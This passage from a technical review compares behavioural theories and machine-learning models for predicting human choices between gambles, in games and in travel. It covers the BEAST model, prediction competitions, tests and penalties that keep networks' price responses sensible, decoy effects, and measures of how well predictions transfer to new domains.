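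BEAST, which has no probability weighting function, assumes that people doubt the stated probabilities and behave as if they were recalling similar situations and choosing what worked best there. Prospect theory assumes that people understand and believe those probabilities, as Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) explain in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations*.

### The competitions of 2015 and 2018

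Two open competitions tested how well models could predict choices between gambles. In the experiments, people faced each problem 25 times. They made the first five choices without feedback, and after each later choice they saw what both gambles had paid. In some problems, they were not told the probabilities of one gamble. Entrants received the choice rates for a set of training problems and had to predict the rates for new ones.

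The 2015 competition had 90 training problems. The table shows the squared errors that Bourgin and colleagues reported on the test problems, including some for methods that researchers tried after the competition.

| Model | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.0739 |
| Random forest | 0.0613 |
| Support vector machine (another flexible learner) | 0.0552 |
| BEAST | 0.0099 |
| Competition winner, a small modification of BEAST | 0.0088 |
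| Random forest with inputs derived from BEAST | 0.0087 |

The neural network's predicted choice rates had a root-mean-square error of 27 percentage points, compared with 10 for BEAST's. No version of prospect theory reached the top ten. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, see the flexible learners' failure as an ordinary case of the bias-variance tradeoff, since each problem took 11 numbers to describe and the learners had only 90 problems to learn from.

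The 2018 competition provided 210 training problems. The organisers published the 60 test problems only after the deadline, so nobody could tune a model to them. Forty-six teams registered and 20 submitted models. The organisers reported the results as an equivalent number of observations (ENO), the number of people whose average choice would predict the next person's choice as well as the model does.

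To see how this works, let S² be the variance of people's responses to the same problem, and let M be the model's mean squared error in predicting the population's choice rate. Predicting the next person from the average of m others gives an expected squared error of S² + S²/m, and predicting from the model gives S² + M. These are equal when m = S²/M, so

ENO = S² / M

Halving the model's error therefore doubles its ENO. M must exclude the sampling error in the observed choice rates. Otherwise, error due to the small number of people in the experiment would count as the model's error.

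| Place in 2018 | Entry | ENO |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Boosted trees with BEAST's prediction and components among the inputs | 23.7 |
| 2nd | Purely behavioural model based heavily on BEAST | 22.7 |
| 16th | The only entry that used no behavioural theory | 15.2 |

You would have to watch about 24 people face a new problem before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the winner did. The winner and the runner-up scored almost the same. If S² were 0.12, the three scores would correspond to squared errors of 0.0051, 0.0053 and 0.0079. According to *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, the organisers' report on the competition, 14 entries, including the runner-up, were not significantly worse than the winner, but the entry without theory was.

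The winning algorithm in the 2018 result took a psychological theory's predictions as an input and did worse without them. Ho and Griffiths therefore seem to go too far in reading the result as a victory for relatively generic machine learning over psychological theories. With 210 problems, machine learning added little to a good theory and could not replace one.

The amount of data needed also depends on the theory. The organisers compared several theories on 48 test problems with known probabilities, using only choices made before any feedback. BEAST had an ENO of 15.2, and a version of cumulative prospect theory with random choice had 7.2. The priority heuristic, which compares gambles one feature at a time, had an ENO of 0.6, so the choices of a single other person would have predicted better. BEAST's parameters came from broader training data, which included choices after feedback and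 problems with hidden probabilities, but prospect theory was designed for exactly this kind of choice. A flexible learner would need much less data to overtake the priority heuristic than BEAST.

### Choices13k and the value of a theory as data grow

To find out what happens with more data, Bourgin and colleagues recruited people online to choose between gambles in 13,006 randomly generated problems. Their dataset, choices13k, contains 242,879 judgments, each of which is one person's response to one problem. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) reports over a million single choices, because people answered each problem five times.

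Bourgin and colleagues trained neural networks on different shares of these data. Some networks started from random weights, while others were first trained to reproduce BEAST's predictions on about 100,000 artificial problems and then used the human data to correct them. The table shows how much lower the pretrained networks' squared error was on held-out problems.

| Human training problems (approximate) | Error reduction from starting with BEAST |
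|---|---|
| 100 | 0.023 |
| 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 10,400 | 0.00002 |

With 100 problems, the head start cut the error from 0.039 to 0.016. With the full training set, both kinds of network had an error of about 0.0095, so the theory no longer added anything the network could not learn from people's choices.

The flexible learners also differed a lot in accuracy. With the full training set, linear regression had an error of 0.040, a random forest 0.014 and the best network 0.009. On the 90 problems of 2015, the random forest had beaten the neural network, so the best learner may also depend on the amount of data.

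### From neural expected utility to a mixture of theories

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used 9,831 of the choices13k problems to find out which assumptions of the classic theories reduced accuracy the most. They started with a tightly restricted model and removed one restriction at a time, using neural networks to learn whatever the remaining restrictions left open. They trained the models on up to about 9,000 problems and tested them on about 1,000 others.

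The first model, neural expected utility, keeps the expected utility formula but lets a network learn the utility function u. Neural prospect theory also learns a function π that turns probabilities into decision weights, so a gamble with prizes x_i and probabilities p_i has the value

V = Σ_i u(x_i) π(p_i)

Next, a "value-based" network can combine a gamble's prizes and probabilities in any way, but it values each gamble independently of the other. The last model is an unconstrained network that takes both gambles as input and predicts the choice directly. Peterson and colleagues call it context-dependent because a gamble's value can depend on the alternative.

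Each step improved the predictions. Going from prospect theory to the value-based network helped more than going from expected utility to prospect theory, and letting the gambles affect each other helped most. The table gives the share of problems in which each model correctly predicted which gamble most people chose.

| Model | Majority choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | 81.41% |
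| Neural prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Context-dependent network | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |

These differences look small partly because the measure ignores how large each majority is. Squared errors separate the models more clearly. In Seror's comparison, the mixture of theories had about half the squared error of neural expected utility.

More flexible models needed more data. A learned utility function beat all the classic utility formulas with a quarter of the data, or a little over 2,000 problems. The learned functions in neural prospect theory needed about a fifth of the data. Cumulative prospect theory, the modern version of prospect theory, predicted better than the original when given as little data as earlier experiments had, but slightly worse with the full dataset. BEAST beat every other model on small samples but fell behind the context-dependent network as the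 data grew. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychological theories may have stayed simple because researchers never had enough data to support more complicated ones.

Giving a model more freedom did not always improve its predictions. Peterson and colleagues tested models that kept the prospect theory formula but let the utility function u and the probability weighting function π depend on other features of the problem. Predictions improved markedly when utility could depend on the prizes in both gambles, but little when it could depend only on the other prizes in the same gamble. Letting both functions depend on all features of the problem brought no further improvement, probably because this model had twice as many parameters as the unconstrained network.

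They used these results to build the mixture of theories, which works in three steps:

1. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model predicts a fixed probability of choosing the worse one, which it learns from the data.
2. For all other problems, one network looks at both gambles and blends two utility functions, and another blends two probability weighting functions.
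3. The model values each gamble with the blended functions and turns the difference into a choice probability.

The functions the mixture learned resemble those in classic theories. One utility function treats gains and losses symmetrically, and the other gives losses more weight. One weighting function leaves probabilities unchanged, and the other overweights small ones. The mixture predicted about as well as the unconstrained network with less data. Much of what the unconstrained network had learned therefore seems to be *when* people behave as each classic theory describes.

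A later result also suggests that prospect theory's main weakness is its neglect of context. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used an automated search over formulas to find a compact version of prospect theory that predicted the majority choice in 82.4% of choices13k problems. This version is practically as accurate as neural prospect theory, so letting the theory's curves take any shape improves its predictions very little. But all of these results come from one dataset, and TU Darmstadt's *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* raises a concern about bias in it.

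### Strategic games

Economic models have also fallen well short of flexible learners at predicting how people play a game for the first time. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 decisions from 4,900 people in 2,416 games. The largest earlier meta-analysis covered one-seventeenth as many games. Each game had two players with two possible actions each, and nobody received feedback between games.

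In their main structural model, people reason a limited number of steps ahead, respond with logit noise and are averse to risk. A level-1 player responds to an opponent who plays at random, and a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent. Zhu and colleagues measured completeness with random play as the baseline and an unconstrained neural network as the benchmark.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
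| Nash equilibrium (each player responds optimally to the other) | 24% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion, same parameters in every game | 82% |
| Level 2, with a network setting the noise for each game | 96% |
| The same, with a network also setting the levels of reasoning | 97% |

The 82% somewhat overstates how well the simple model does, because random play is an easy baseline to beat. Still, most of the remaining gap closes when noise can vary from game to game. In the 96% model, networks set both the noise in people's own responses and the noise people expect in their opponents' responses. The first mattered more. Zhu and colleagues then built an index of game complexity from features such as the number of reasoning steps needed to find the equilibrium. In a new experiment with 500 other games, people took longer over games with a higher index and were less sure of their choices,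 although both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

Large networks can also have flexibility they don't need. GameNet, a leading neural network for predicting play, has one part that predicts how people act when they don't think about their opponent, and another that adds steps of strategic reasoning. d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *ElementaryNet*, proved that the first part is flexible enough to model strategic reasoning by itself. They designed a replacement that cannot, because it reduces the two players' payoffs in each outcome to a single number before further processing. This leaves too little information to both predict the opponent's action and respond to it.

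Without the strategic part, the restricted network did far worse than GameNet's network. When both included the strategic part, which theory provides, their performance was statistically indistinguishable. GameNet also has a useful restriction, which is that reordering the actions in a game reorders its predictions in the same way. It doesn't have to learn from data that the order is irrelevant, so it needs fewer parameters.

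### A case where four parameters were enough

Sometimes a flexible learner predicts hardly any better than a simple parametric model. Mu and colleagues compared several models of the bingo-cage experiment. Their structural logit has four parameters: a weight on the evidence, a weight on the starting odds, a leaning towards one cage, and a noise scale. Its log-likelihood was −1773, compared with −1772 for a five-parameter neural network. Deeper networks that worked from the raw inputs needed far more parameters and did not predict substantially better.

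The design of the experiment helps explain this. Three starting probabilities and seven possible counts of one type of ball gave only 21 situations, so a sensible formula had few chances to go wrong. The 221 students also made at most 20 choices each. But simplicity alone was not enough, because an older model with four parameters fitted much worse. It assumed that people guess at random equally often in easy and hard cases, when they make fewer mistakes in easy ones. The structural logit missed some differences between people, and a version with three types of people fitted better. All these scores come from the data used to fit the models, so they are weaker evidence than the competition results.

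### Do prediction contests identify good theories?

Sifar and Srivastava (2022), in *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models*, argue that the accuracy of recent models is an illusion. They asked 58 people to choose between a safe and a risky option in 60 problems, and repeated half of the problems for each person at least a week later. Across the repeated problems, the shares of people choosing the risky option in the two sessions correlated at about 0.85. Yet BEAST reportedly explains more than 90% of the variance in choice rates. Sifar and Srivastava find it implausible that a model could match people's choices more closely than their own repeated choices do.

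Sampling noise makes this result less surprising, because each repeated problem had only about 29 respondents and both sets of choice rates are therefore noisy. If the noise is independent and equally large in the two sessions, a model that predicted the true rates exactly would have a correlation of √0.85 = 0.92 with either session. With four times as many respondents, the correlation between sessions would rise to about 0.96, and a perfect model could explain 96% of the variance. Individual people's first answers predicted their own second answers considerably better than the baseline model did.

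Sifar and Srivastava make a better argument by fitting models to one session and testing them on the other. The correlation for the winner of a 2010 competition fell by about 10%, and its squared error more than doubled. The 2015 and 2018 competitions tested models on new problems, so overfitting could not inflate the scores in this way, but their rankings were still sensitive to the choice of problems. Bourgin and colleagues drew repeated samples of 210 problems from choices13k and found that BEAST's error varied widely from sample to sample. The 2018 competition had only 60 test problems, which was enough to show that models that ignored theory predicted worse, but too few to determine which of the top 14 or so models was best.

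Erev and colleagues defend competitions on other grounds. They argue that reviewers favour papers that share their assumptions, so a field can keep refining one family of models for decades. Contest entries are scored only on their predictions, which leaves entrants free to assume what they like. Erev is not neutral here, since he helped to create BEAST and organise both competitions. He and his colleagues question what anyone can learn from a deep understanding of models that consistently predict badly. They also concede that accuracy is not enough, since a complicated algorithm could win without teaching anyone much about how people choose. They therefore propose a second contest, in which judges read a one-page description of each model and try to anticipate its predictions for new problems. A model would score well only if the judges could anticipate its predictions and those predictions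 matched what people chose. Under those rules, the purely behavioural runner-up of 2018 might well have beaten the winner, whose boosted trees used 38 inputs.

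## Checking that a flexible model responds sensibly to prices and options

Prediction contests measure accuracy on choices made under conditions similar to those in the training data. Transport planners usually want to know what happens when conditions change, for example how many passengers a railway will lose if it raises fares. A network that predicts current choices very well can still forecast that more people will take the train when fares rise.

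Suppose commuters from the inner suburbs pay 2 dollars for the train and 20% of them take it. Commuters from the outer suburbs pay 6 dollars and 60% take it, because parking is scarce where they work, but the data do not record parking. A network trained on these data learns that higher fares go with more train use. It may well predict that raising the inner-suburb fare to 3 dollars would increase the share taking the train from 20% to about 30%. Held-out commuters follow the same pattern, so testing the network on them would not reveal the mistake.

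A linear logit fitted to these data would make the same mistake, with a cost coefficient of +0.45 per dollar. But the analyst would see the wrong sign at once and could look for the missing variable. If the coefficient β is negative, the logit cannot predict that anyone will respond to a higher fare by taking the train more often. The slope of the probability P with respect to the option's own cost c is

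∂P/∂c = β · P · (1 − P)

and P(1 − P) is always positive. In a neural network the slope can be negative for one person and positive for another, and no single coefficient reveals its sign.

Planners use these slopes to calculate two quantities. The elasticity of demand, (∂P/∂c)·(c/P), is the percentage change in the probability when cost rises by 1%. The value of travel time is what a traveller would pay to save an hour, and it equals the slope with respect to time divided by the slope with respect to cost. Governments use it to decide whether a faster line is worth building. If the cost slope has the wrong sign, the value of time is negative, and if the cost slope is close to zero, the value of time can be very large.

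### Raising one price slightly

Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, propose a measure of behavioural regularity that requires only the model's predictions:

1. Raise the cost of one option slightly for one person and leave everything else unchanged.
2. Record the change in the predicted probability of that option.
3. Repeat this for everyone, and report the share of people for whom the probability falls.

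For N people, with ΔP_n the change in person n's probability and Δc_n the change in cost, the score is

B = (1/N) Σ_n 1{ ΔP_n / Δc_n < ε }

where 1{·} equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. Strong regularity sets ε = 0, so only people whose probability falls count. Weak regularity sets ε to a small positive number, so people who do not respond also count. (In their calculations, Feng and colleagues set the strong threshold slightly below zero for numerical stability, so even a logit can score 99.8%.)

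The table applies the test to five people whose train fare rises by 10 cents.

| Person | Probability before | Probability after | Change per dollar | Change per extra hour | Value of time (dollars per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0% | 59.7% | −0.03 | −0.60 | 20 |
| B | 35.0% | 34.9% | −0.01 | −0.30 | 30 |
| C | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0 | −0.02 | undefined |
| D | 20.0% | 19.8% | −0.02 | −0.30 | 15 |
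| E | 45.0% | 45.2% | +0.02 | −0.40 | −20 |

Strong regularity is 60%, because the probability falls for A, B and D. Weak regularity is 80%, because C also counts. Total predicted demand falls by an average of 0.008 per person per dollar, so an analyst who checked only the total would miss the problem with E. The average of the four defined values of time, 11.25 dollars, also looks reasonable.

Analysts should report both weak and strong regularity, because a model that ignored fares altogether would score 100% on the weak version and 0% on the strong one. Neither version checks the size of the response. If B's slope were −0.0001 instead of −0.01, B would still pass in principle, but its value of time would be 3,000 dollars an hour.

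### Failures in recent models

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, ran this kind of test on TabPFN and on Mitra, a similar pretrained network. One dataset was a survey in which 728 people chose between smart wearable devices. When the price of a device rose by 1% of its observed range, the predicted probability of choosing it fell in only 41% of cases for TabPFN and 46% for Mitra. Both networks were more accurate than the logit (67% compared with 63%).

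Some of these failures may be flat spots, where such a small step does not change the prediction. But when Wang, Sun and colleagues took a larger step, raising prices by 10% in 14 combinations of network, dataset and option, the predicted market share rose in four of them. In the worst case, TabPFN predicted that a device would gain 4.4 percentage points of market share, while the logit predicted a loss of 4.8.

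In the earlier *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice* (2026), the same team reported that Mitra passed the test for only 51% of London trips. They suggest that people who take expensive trips in the data may tend to be wealthier and to strongly prefer a particular mode, which is the same kind of problem as in the commuter example. For travel between Swiss cities, Mitra's median value of time was 0.30 francs an hour, so a planner who relied on it would see almost no benefit in faster trains. Published estimates are between 50 and 100 francs an hour.

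Other flexible models have similar problems. In *Designing Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Discrete Choice with Network Effects* (2025), a general-purpose network estimated negative values of time for a significant number of people, while networks designed for choice data estimated positive values for most people. *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the share of trips with sensible slopes for both time and cost varies considerably across several models of London travel, especially for cars.

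### Penalising wrongly signed slopes

Feng and colleagues' remedy is to change what the network minimises during training:

training loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ_n R_n

R_n is the sum of person n's wrongly signed slopes, so a slope with the right sign adds nothing. If the penalty covered only the cost slopes of the five people above, it would be 0.02λ, all of it from E. Setting λ = 0 gives an ordinary network, and a larger λ puts more weight on getting the signs right. Feng and colleagues chose λ using validation data. They also tried penalising the slopes of each option's utility or of the log-likelihood instead of those of the probability.

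The tests used travel surveys from Chicago and London, in which people drove, took public transport, or walked or cycled. Each city's survey provided one random sample of 10,000 trips and another of 1,000. In a third sample, of 10,000 trips, the most expensive fifth was held out to test the networks outside their training range. Trips were ranked by driving cost in Chicago and by public transport fare in London. In Chicago, the average driving cost was about $7 in the training data and $16 in the test data.

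The table shows results on test data, averaged over ten networks. Each row uses the penalty that gave the best test log-likelihood, which slightly overstates the method's performance.

| Sample | Strong regularity, no penalty | Strong regularity, penalty | Log-likelihood, no penalty | Log-likelihood, penalty | Log-likelihood, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 10,000 trips | 88.8% | 99.0% | −1352 | −1344 | −1426 |
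| London, 10,000 trips | 95.0% | 99.4% | −1292 | −1289 | −1367 |
| Chicago, 1,000 trips | 66.4% | 98.5% | −375 | −368 | −380 |
| London, 1,000 trips | 90.4% | 99.2% | −323 | −318 | −331 |
| Chicago, expensive trips | 31.7% | 92.3% | −1356 | −1168 | −2026 |
| London, expensive trips | 18.5% | 97.9% | −1138 | −1108 | −1302 |

Feng and colleagues report in their abstract that regularity rises by about 6 percentage points for large samples, 20 for small samples and 65 for poorly performing networks outside their training range. These figures are close to the probability penalty's average effects across both cities and both versions of regularity, which are 6.3, 19.4 and 64.5 points.

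The abstract also reports a 1.7% improvement in log-likelihood for small samples, which appears to be the average of 1.9% in Chicago with the probability penalty and 1.5% in London with the utility penalty. In London, the probability penalty made the log-likelihood 1.9% worse. An analyst with 1,000 trips can expect much more sensible slopes from the penalty, but not necessarily better predictions.

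A model can predict choices accurately and still respond to prices in the wrong direction. In Chicago, for example, the ordinary network predicted expensive trips far better than the logit did, but its response to driving cost had the right sign for less than a third of them.

The best λ depends on the amount of data. With 10,000 trips, a moderate penalty barely affected accuracy, and a strong one reduced it. With 1,000 trips, a moderate penalty could improve both regularity and accuracy, probably because it stopped the network from fitting chance patterns in the small sample. Penalising the size of all slopes, a common technique in machine learning, did not help. In Chicago, one version of this penalty reduced strong regularity from 89% to 71% because it flattened the demand curves.

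Feng and colleagues applied their penalty at observed trips. In *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Discrete Choice Models*, Haj Yahia, Mansour and Toledo (2023) instead generated pairs of artificial travellers who differ only in one time or cost, and penalised the network when its predictions for a pair differed in the wrong direction. The artificial trips can be longer or more expensive than any in the data, so the analyst can also constrain the model where it extrapolates.

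The data came from a Swiss survey about Swissmetro, a proposed new transport system, in which people chose between it, an ordinary train and a car. Without the penalty, the network gave negative values of time for 25% to 31% of travellers, depending on the mode. The penalty cut this to 0.1% or less, and test accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.1%. Values with the correct sign could still be implausibly large. In another penalised network, a few travellers had cost slopes close to zero, which raised the mean value of time for car travel to 2,747 francs an hour, while the median was 107.

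### Hard constraints and averaging

A penalty discourages wrong signs but does not rule them out. An analyst who needs a guarantee can build the correct signs into the model. In one type of monotone network, the weights that carry cost through the network can have only one sign, so a higher cost can never make an option more attractive. This restriction can make predictions much less accurate. When Wang, Sun and colleagues tried such a network on London travel data, it predicted only 53% of choices correctly, compared with 71% for the logit. On the Swiss and wearables data, it was about as accurate as the logit.

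Lattice networks are less restrictive. *Multiple Discrete-Continuous Choice Models with Flexible and Partially Monotonic Utility Functions* (Lee, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes them as lookup tables with interpolation. The network rescales each input to between 0 and 1, learns a value for each corner of the resulting square or cube, and averages the corner values at points in between.

Suppose the inputs are cost and time, and the utilities at the corners are 0 (both low), −1 (only cost high), −2 (only time high) and −4 (both high). At a cost of 0.3 and a time of 0.7, the corners have weights 0.21, 0.09, 0.49 and 0.21, in the same order, so the utility is −1.91. Raising cost to 0.4 lowers utility to −2.08. Utility falls with cost everywhere in the square because it falls along both edges where only cost changes, from 0 to −1 and from −2 to −4. The analyst therefore needs to constrain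 only the corner values and the rescaling.

Kim and Bansal (2024), in *A new flexible and partially monotonic discrete choice model*, compared a lattice network with an ordinary one on simulated choices, where they knew the true willingness to pay. The ordinary network predicted choices slightly better, but the lattice network recovered willingness to pay much more accurately. This is strong evidence for using constraints to estimate the value of time, although the constraint was presumably true in the simulation.

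A constraint that allows a slope of zero can also produce a model in which prices have no effect. Feng and colleagues tested two constraints on TasteNet, a network that learns only the taste parameters of a logit. In the large Chicago sample, the constraint that allowed zero cost coefficients gave weak regularity of 100% but strong regularity of only 43%. The constraint that kept them strictly negative gave strong regularity of 99.9%. In the example of the suburban commuters, forcing the logit's coefficient to be zero or less would give exactly zero, because the best-fitting value is positive. This would remove the absurd prediction but would not show how commuters respond to fares.

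Random-utility networks, such as RUMnet, guarantee that adding an option never raises another option's probability (the regularity axiom), because they learn a flexible utility for each option but are still random utility models. Regularity does not ensure that utility falls with cost. Haj Yahia and colleagues also tested a network that calculates each option's utility from that option's own attributes and the traveller's characteristics, then applies the logit formula. This network also satisfies the axiom, but without a penalty it gave 4% to 6% of travellers a negative value of time.

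Averaging many networks is the easiest remedy, but it is unreliable. It reduces errors caused by the networks' different random starting weights, but not errors that they all learn from the same data. In Feng and colleagues' large Chicago sample, all the ordinary networks predicted that demand for driving would rise with its cost over some range, and so did their average. Haj Yahia and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging gave mostly reasonable results for the population but still left some individuals with negative values of time.

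### Decoys and the regularity axiom

People break some of the rules that economists would like to impose, so an irregularity in a model's predictions may reflect real behavior. The best-known case is the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. *On the estimation of discrete choice models to capture irrational customer behaviors* (2021) describes an experiment with subscriptions to *The Economist* in which adding a decoy raised the share of people choosing one of the original options from 32% to 84%.

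No random utility model can reproduce this. Someone who likes the combined print and internet subscription best out of three options must still like it best when one of the other two is removed. Adding an option can therefore take customers away from the combined subscription but never bring it new ones. This holds for nested and mixed logits too, however many parameters they have.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Neural Network Based Choice Model for Assortment Optimization*, built a network whose input is the list of available options, so each option's score can depend on which others are available. They simulated choices based on the subscription experiment, with different shares and an option to buy nothing, and trained the network on 8,000 of them. The table compares its predictions with those of a logit.

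| Option | True share without and with print-only | Network | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only, 59 dollars | 57%, then 29% | 58%, then 31% | 43%, then 43% |
| Print and internet, 125 dollars | 29%, then 57% | 28%, then 55% | 43%, then 43% |
| Print only, 125 dollars | not offered, then 0% | not offered, then 1% | not offered, then 0% |
| No purchase | 14%, then 14% | 14%, then 13% | 14%, then 14% |

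The logit fits a compromise between the two menus and is wrong about both. The network's success shows that it can represent a decoy effect, but it was trained on choices from both menus, so this did not test whether it could predict the effect of a new decoy.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, designed a network that makes such effects easier to interpret. It writes the utility of option j on menu S as a sum:

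u_j(S) = v_j + Σ_k v_j(k) + Σ_{k,l} v_j(k, l) + …

The first term is the option's own value, the second adds the effect of each of the other options on the menu, and the third adds the joint effects of pairs. If k is a decoy that helps option j, v_j(k) is positive. In the subscription table, adding the print-only option raises the utility of the combined subscription by 1.35 relative to internet only, since the logarithm of the ratio of the combined share to the internet-only share rises from −0.68 to +0.68. Only relative effects like this can be estimated, because adding the same amount to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged.

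DeepHalo predicted better than RUMnet on London travel, with a loss of 0.643 per choice compared with 0.683, and on Expedia hotel bookings, with 2.526 compared with 2.578. Everyone in the London data chooses from the same four modes, so the improvement there can't come from capturing decoy effects, which occur when an option is added. It must come from something else, such as letting the appeal of driving depend on how long the bus takes.

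Models without neural networks can also break the axiom. Berbeglia (2018), in *The Generalized Stochastic Preference Choice Model*, adds some non-rational types of customer to a random utility model. For example, one type might always buy the second-cheapest camera. If the shop added a new cheapest camera, this customer would switch to the one that was cheapest before. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) derives decoy effects from the way people combine rankings on different attributes. Suppose x beats y on quality, y beats x on price, and a person adds up each option's ranks, so the two tie. A decoy that ranks between them on quality and last on price pushes y down to third on quality but leaves x's ranks unchanged, so x wins.

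### Behaviour or artefact

An analyst who finds an irregularity in a fitted network therefore has to decide whether to remove it. The most convincing evidence that it is real comes from an experiment that randomly assigns people to different prices or menus. If the combined subscription sells better in the group that is also offered a print-only subscription, by more than chance would explain, the experiment establishes the effect without a model. Ordinary travel surveys rarely allow such a clean comparison, because people who face high fares differ in other ways from those who face low ones.

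Without an experiment, the analyst can check how much data lies near the irregularity. *A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions* (2026) fits several versions of a constrained model to the same trips. The versions give similar curves where there are many observations but diverge for very long or expensive trips. An upturn in demand that appears only at the highest fares is therefore probably an artefact. The analyst should also retrain the network with different starting weights and resampled data. An irregularity that appears in only some of the retrained networks is likely to be noise, but one that persists could still come from a missing variable.

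Another check is to impose the rule and see whether predictions on held-out data get worse. Feng and colleagues note that their penalised networks predicted better than TasteNets with hard constraints, and suggest that some travellers may really respond irregularly. This is weak evidence, because TasteNet also forces utility to be linear in time and cost. A fairer comparison uses the same network with and without the penalty. In the large Chicago sample, the penalty raised strong regularity from 89% to 99% and slightly improved the log-likelihood. Allowing irregular responses did not improve the network's predictions, so there is little reason to think those responses were real.

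Even if imposing the rule makes predictions worse, the irregularity may be an artefact. In the suburban example, a model given only the fare predicts held-out commuters' choices best when it gets the effect of fares backwards, because the test data are missing the same variable. The check is more informative when fares vary for reasons unrelated to who is travelling.

Finally, the analyst can check whether the irregularity occurs where a psychological explanation would predict it. A high price can plausibly signal quality for an unfamiliar wine, but much less plausibly for a train someone takes every day. Shubatt and Yang model decoys as affecting choices only when the original options are hard to compare, and they cite evidence that the effect is weaker in familiar settings. An apparent decoy effect is therefore more credible among unfamiliar laptops with very different strengths than among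 the routes of a daily commute.

A shop that finds a real decoy effect should use a model that can break the regularity axiom, which says that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. The shop can still require demand for each product to fall with its own price, because a decoy effect is not evidence that demand rises with price. It can test the axiom separately by removing one option from each customer's menu and counting how often the predicted probability of a remaining option falls. In those cases the removed option is a decoy according to the model, and the shop can then try removing it for a random half of its customers.

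## Testing whether predictions carry over to new people and tasks

A model's predictions can change sensibly with prices and menus and still be inaccurate for people or problems unlike those in its training data. How much a test reveals about this depends on which data the analyst holds out.

| What is new in the test data | What to hold out | Example with lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Only the observations | Random answers | Further answers from the same people about the same lotteries |
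| The people | Everything from some people | Classmates of the original participants price the same lotteries |
| The choice problems | Every answer to some problems | The same people price lotteries with larger prizes |
| The relation between problem and choice | A whole source of data | A more cautious population prices the same lotteries |

In their work on transfer, Andrews and colleagues use "covariate shift" for a change in the mix of problems and "model shift" for a change in how people respond to a given problem. In the earlier notation for misspecified models, covariate shift changes q(x) and model shift changes g(y|x).

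An example adapted from theirs shows why the difference matters. Suppose the training data contain a single lottery, a 50% chance of winning $10 and otherwise nothing, and people value it at $3. Expected utility with power utility fits this valuation exactly with α = 0.58. A decision tree also fits it exactly, by predicting $3 for every lottery.

| Test data | Actual value | Expected utility (squared error) | Decision tree (squared error) |
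|---|---|---|---|
| Same lottery, less cautious people | 4 | 3 (1) | 3 (1) |
| New lottery: 10% chance of 20 dollars, otherwise 10 | 11 | 10.87 (0.02) | 3 (64) |

Both models make the same mistake about the less cautious people, because neither has any information about them. Only the tree fails on the new lottery, because it lacks expected utility's rule linking one lottery to another.

### Three measures of transfer

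Andrews and colleagues call each source of data a domain. Write e(A→B) for the error in domain B of a method trained on domain A, and e(B→B) for its error when trained and measured on B's own data. Their three measures are

transfer error = e(A→B)

normalised transfer error = e(A→B) / (lowest e(B→B) among all the methods compared)

transfer deterioration = e(A→B) / (the same method's e(B→B))

Suppose a model trained on Swiss students has an error of 6 dollars when it predicts the prices that Australian students give. Retraining it on the Australian data reduces the error to 5 dollars, and the best available method has an error of 4.80 dollars on the same data. The normalised transfer error is 6/4.80 = 1.25, and the transfer deterioration is 6/5 = 1.2.

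The first two measures help an analyst choose a model for a place without data. When results from several places are combined, normalising keeps the places where people are hardest to predict from dominating the average. Deterioration indicates how much the analyst would gain by collecting local data and retraining. It does not measure how good the model is, since a model that is equally wrong everywhere has a deterioration of 1.

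### From pairs of domains to a forecast interval

An analyst with data from several domains can train a model on each one, test it on the others, and use the results to forecast the error in a new domain. The next table gives made-up normalised transfer errors for four subject pools.

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | Tested on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
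| B | 1.2 | | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| C | 1.4 | 1.2 | | 2.8 |
| D | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | |

Suppose the analyst trains the model on one of these four pools, picked at random, and applies it to a fifth. If the pools are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance sets the fifth apart, the normalised error will lie between 1.1 and 2.8 with a probability of at least 60%. The bound is 60% because the analyst has seen 12 of the 20 ordered pairs of training and test pools that five pools would give.

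With more pools, the analyst can cut off a share s of the errors at each end and still have a useful guarantee. For n pools and one training pool, the probability is at least

(1 − 2s) · (n − 1) / (n + 1)

With 44 pools and s = 5%, this is 86%. Andrews and colleagues originally proved a bound of 81% for the same interval. The tighter bound comes from *Computational Methods in Economics* (Wu, 2026), a dissertation that contains the latest version of their study.

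The method requires no assumption about how people choose or how similar the pools are. It also works for quantities other than prediction error, such as the difference between two pools' estimates of α. The interval would not shrink to a point even with thousands of pools, because it describes how much errors really vary from one pair to another.

The main weakness is the assumption of exchangeability. Wu gives the example of energy-conservation experiments at sites whose characteristics were correlated with the size of the effect, so later sites could differ systematically from early ones. An analyst worried about this can instead assume that any kind of pool is at most Γ times more or less likely to turn up as the target than in the existing data. The analyst then widens the interval to allow for the worst case, and n + Γ² replaces n + 1 in the formula. With 44 pools and Γ = 3, the guarantee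 falls from 86% to 73%.

### Risk preferences in 44 subject pools

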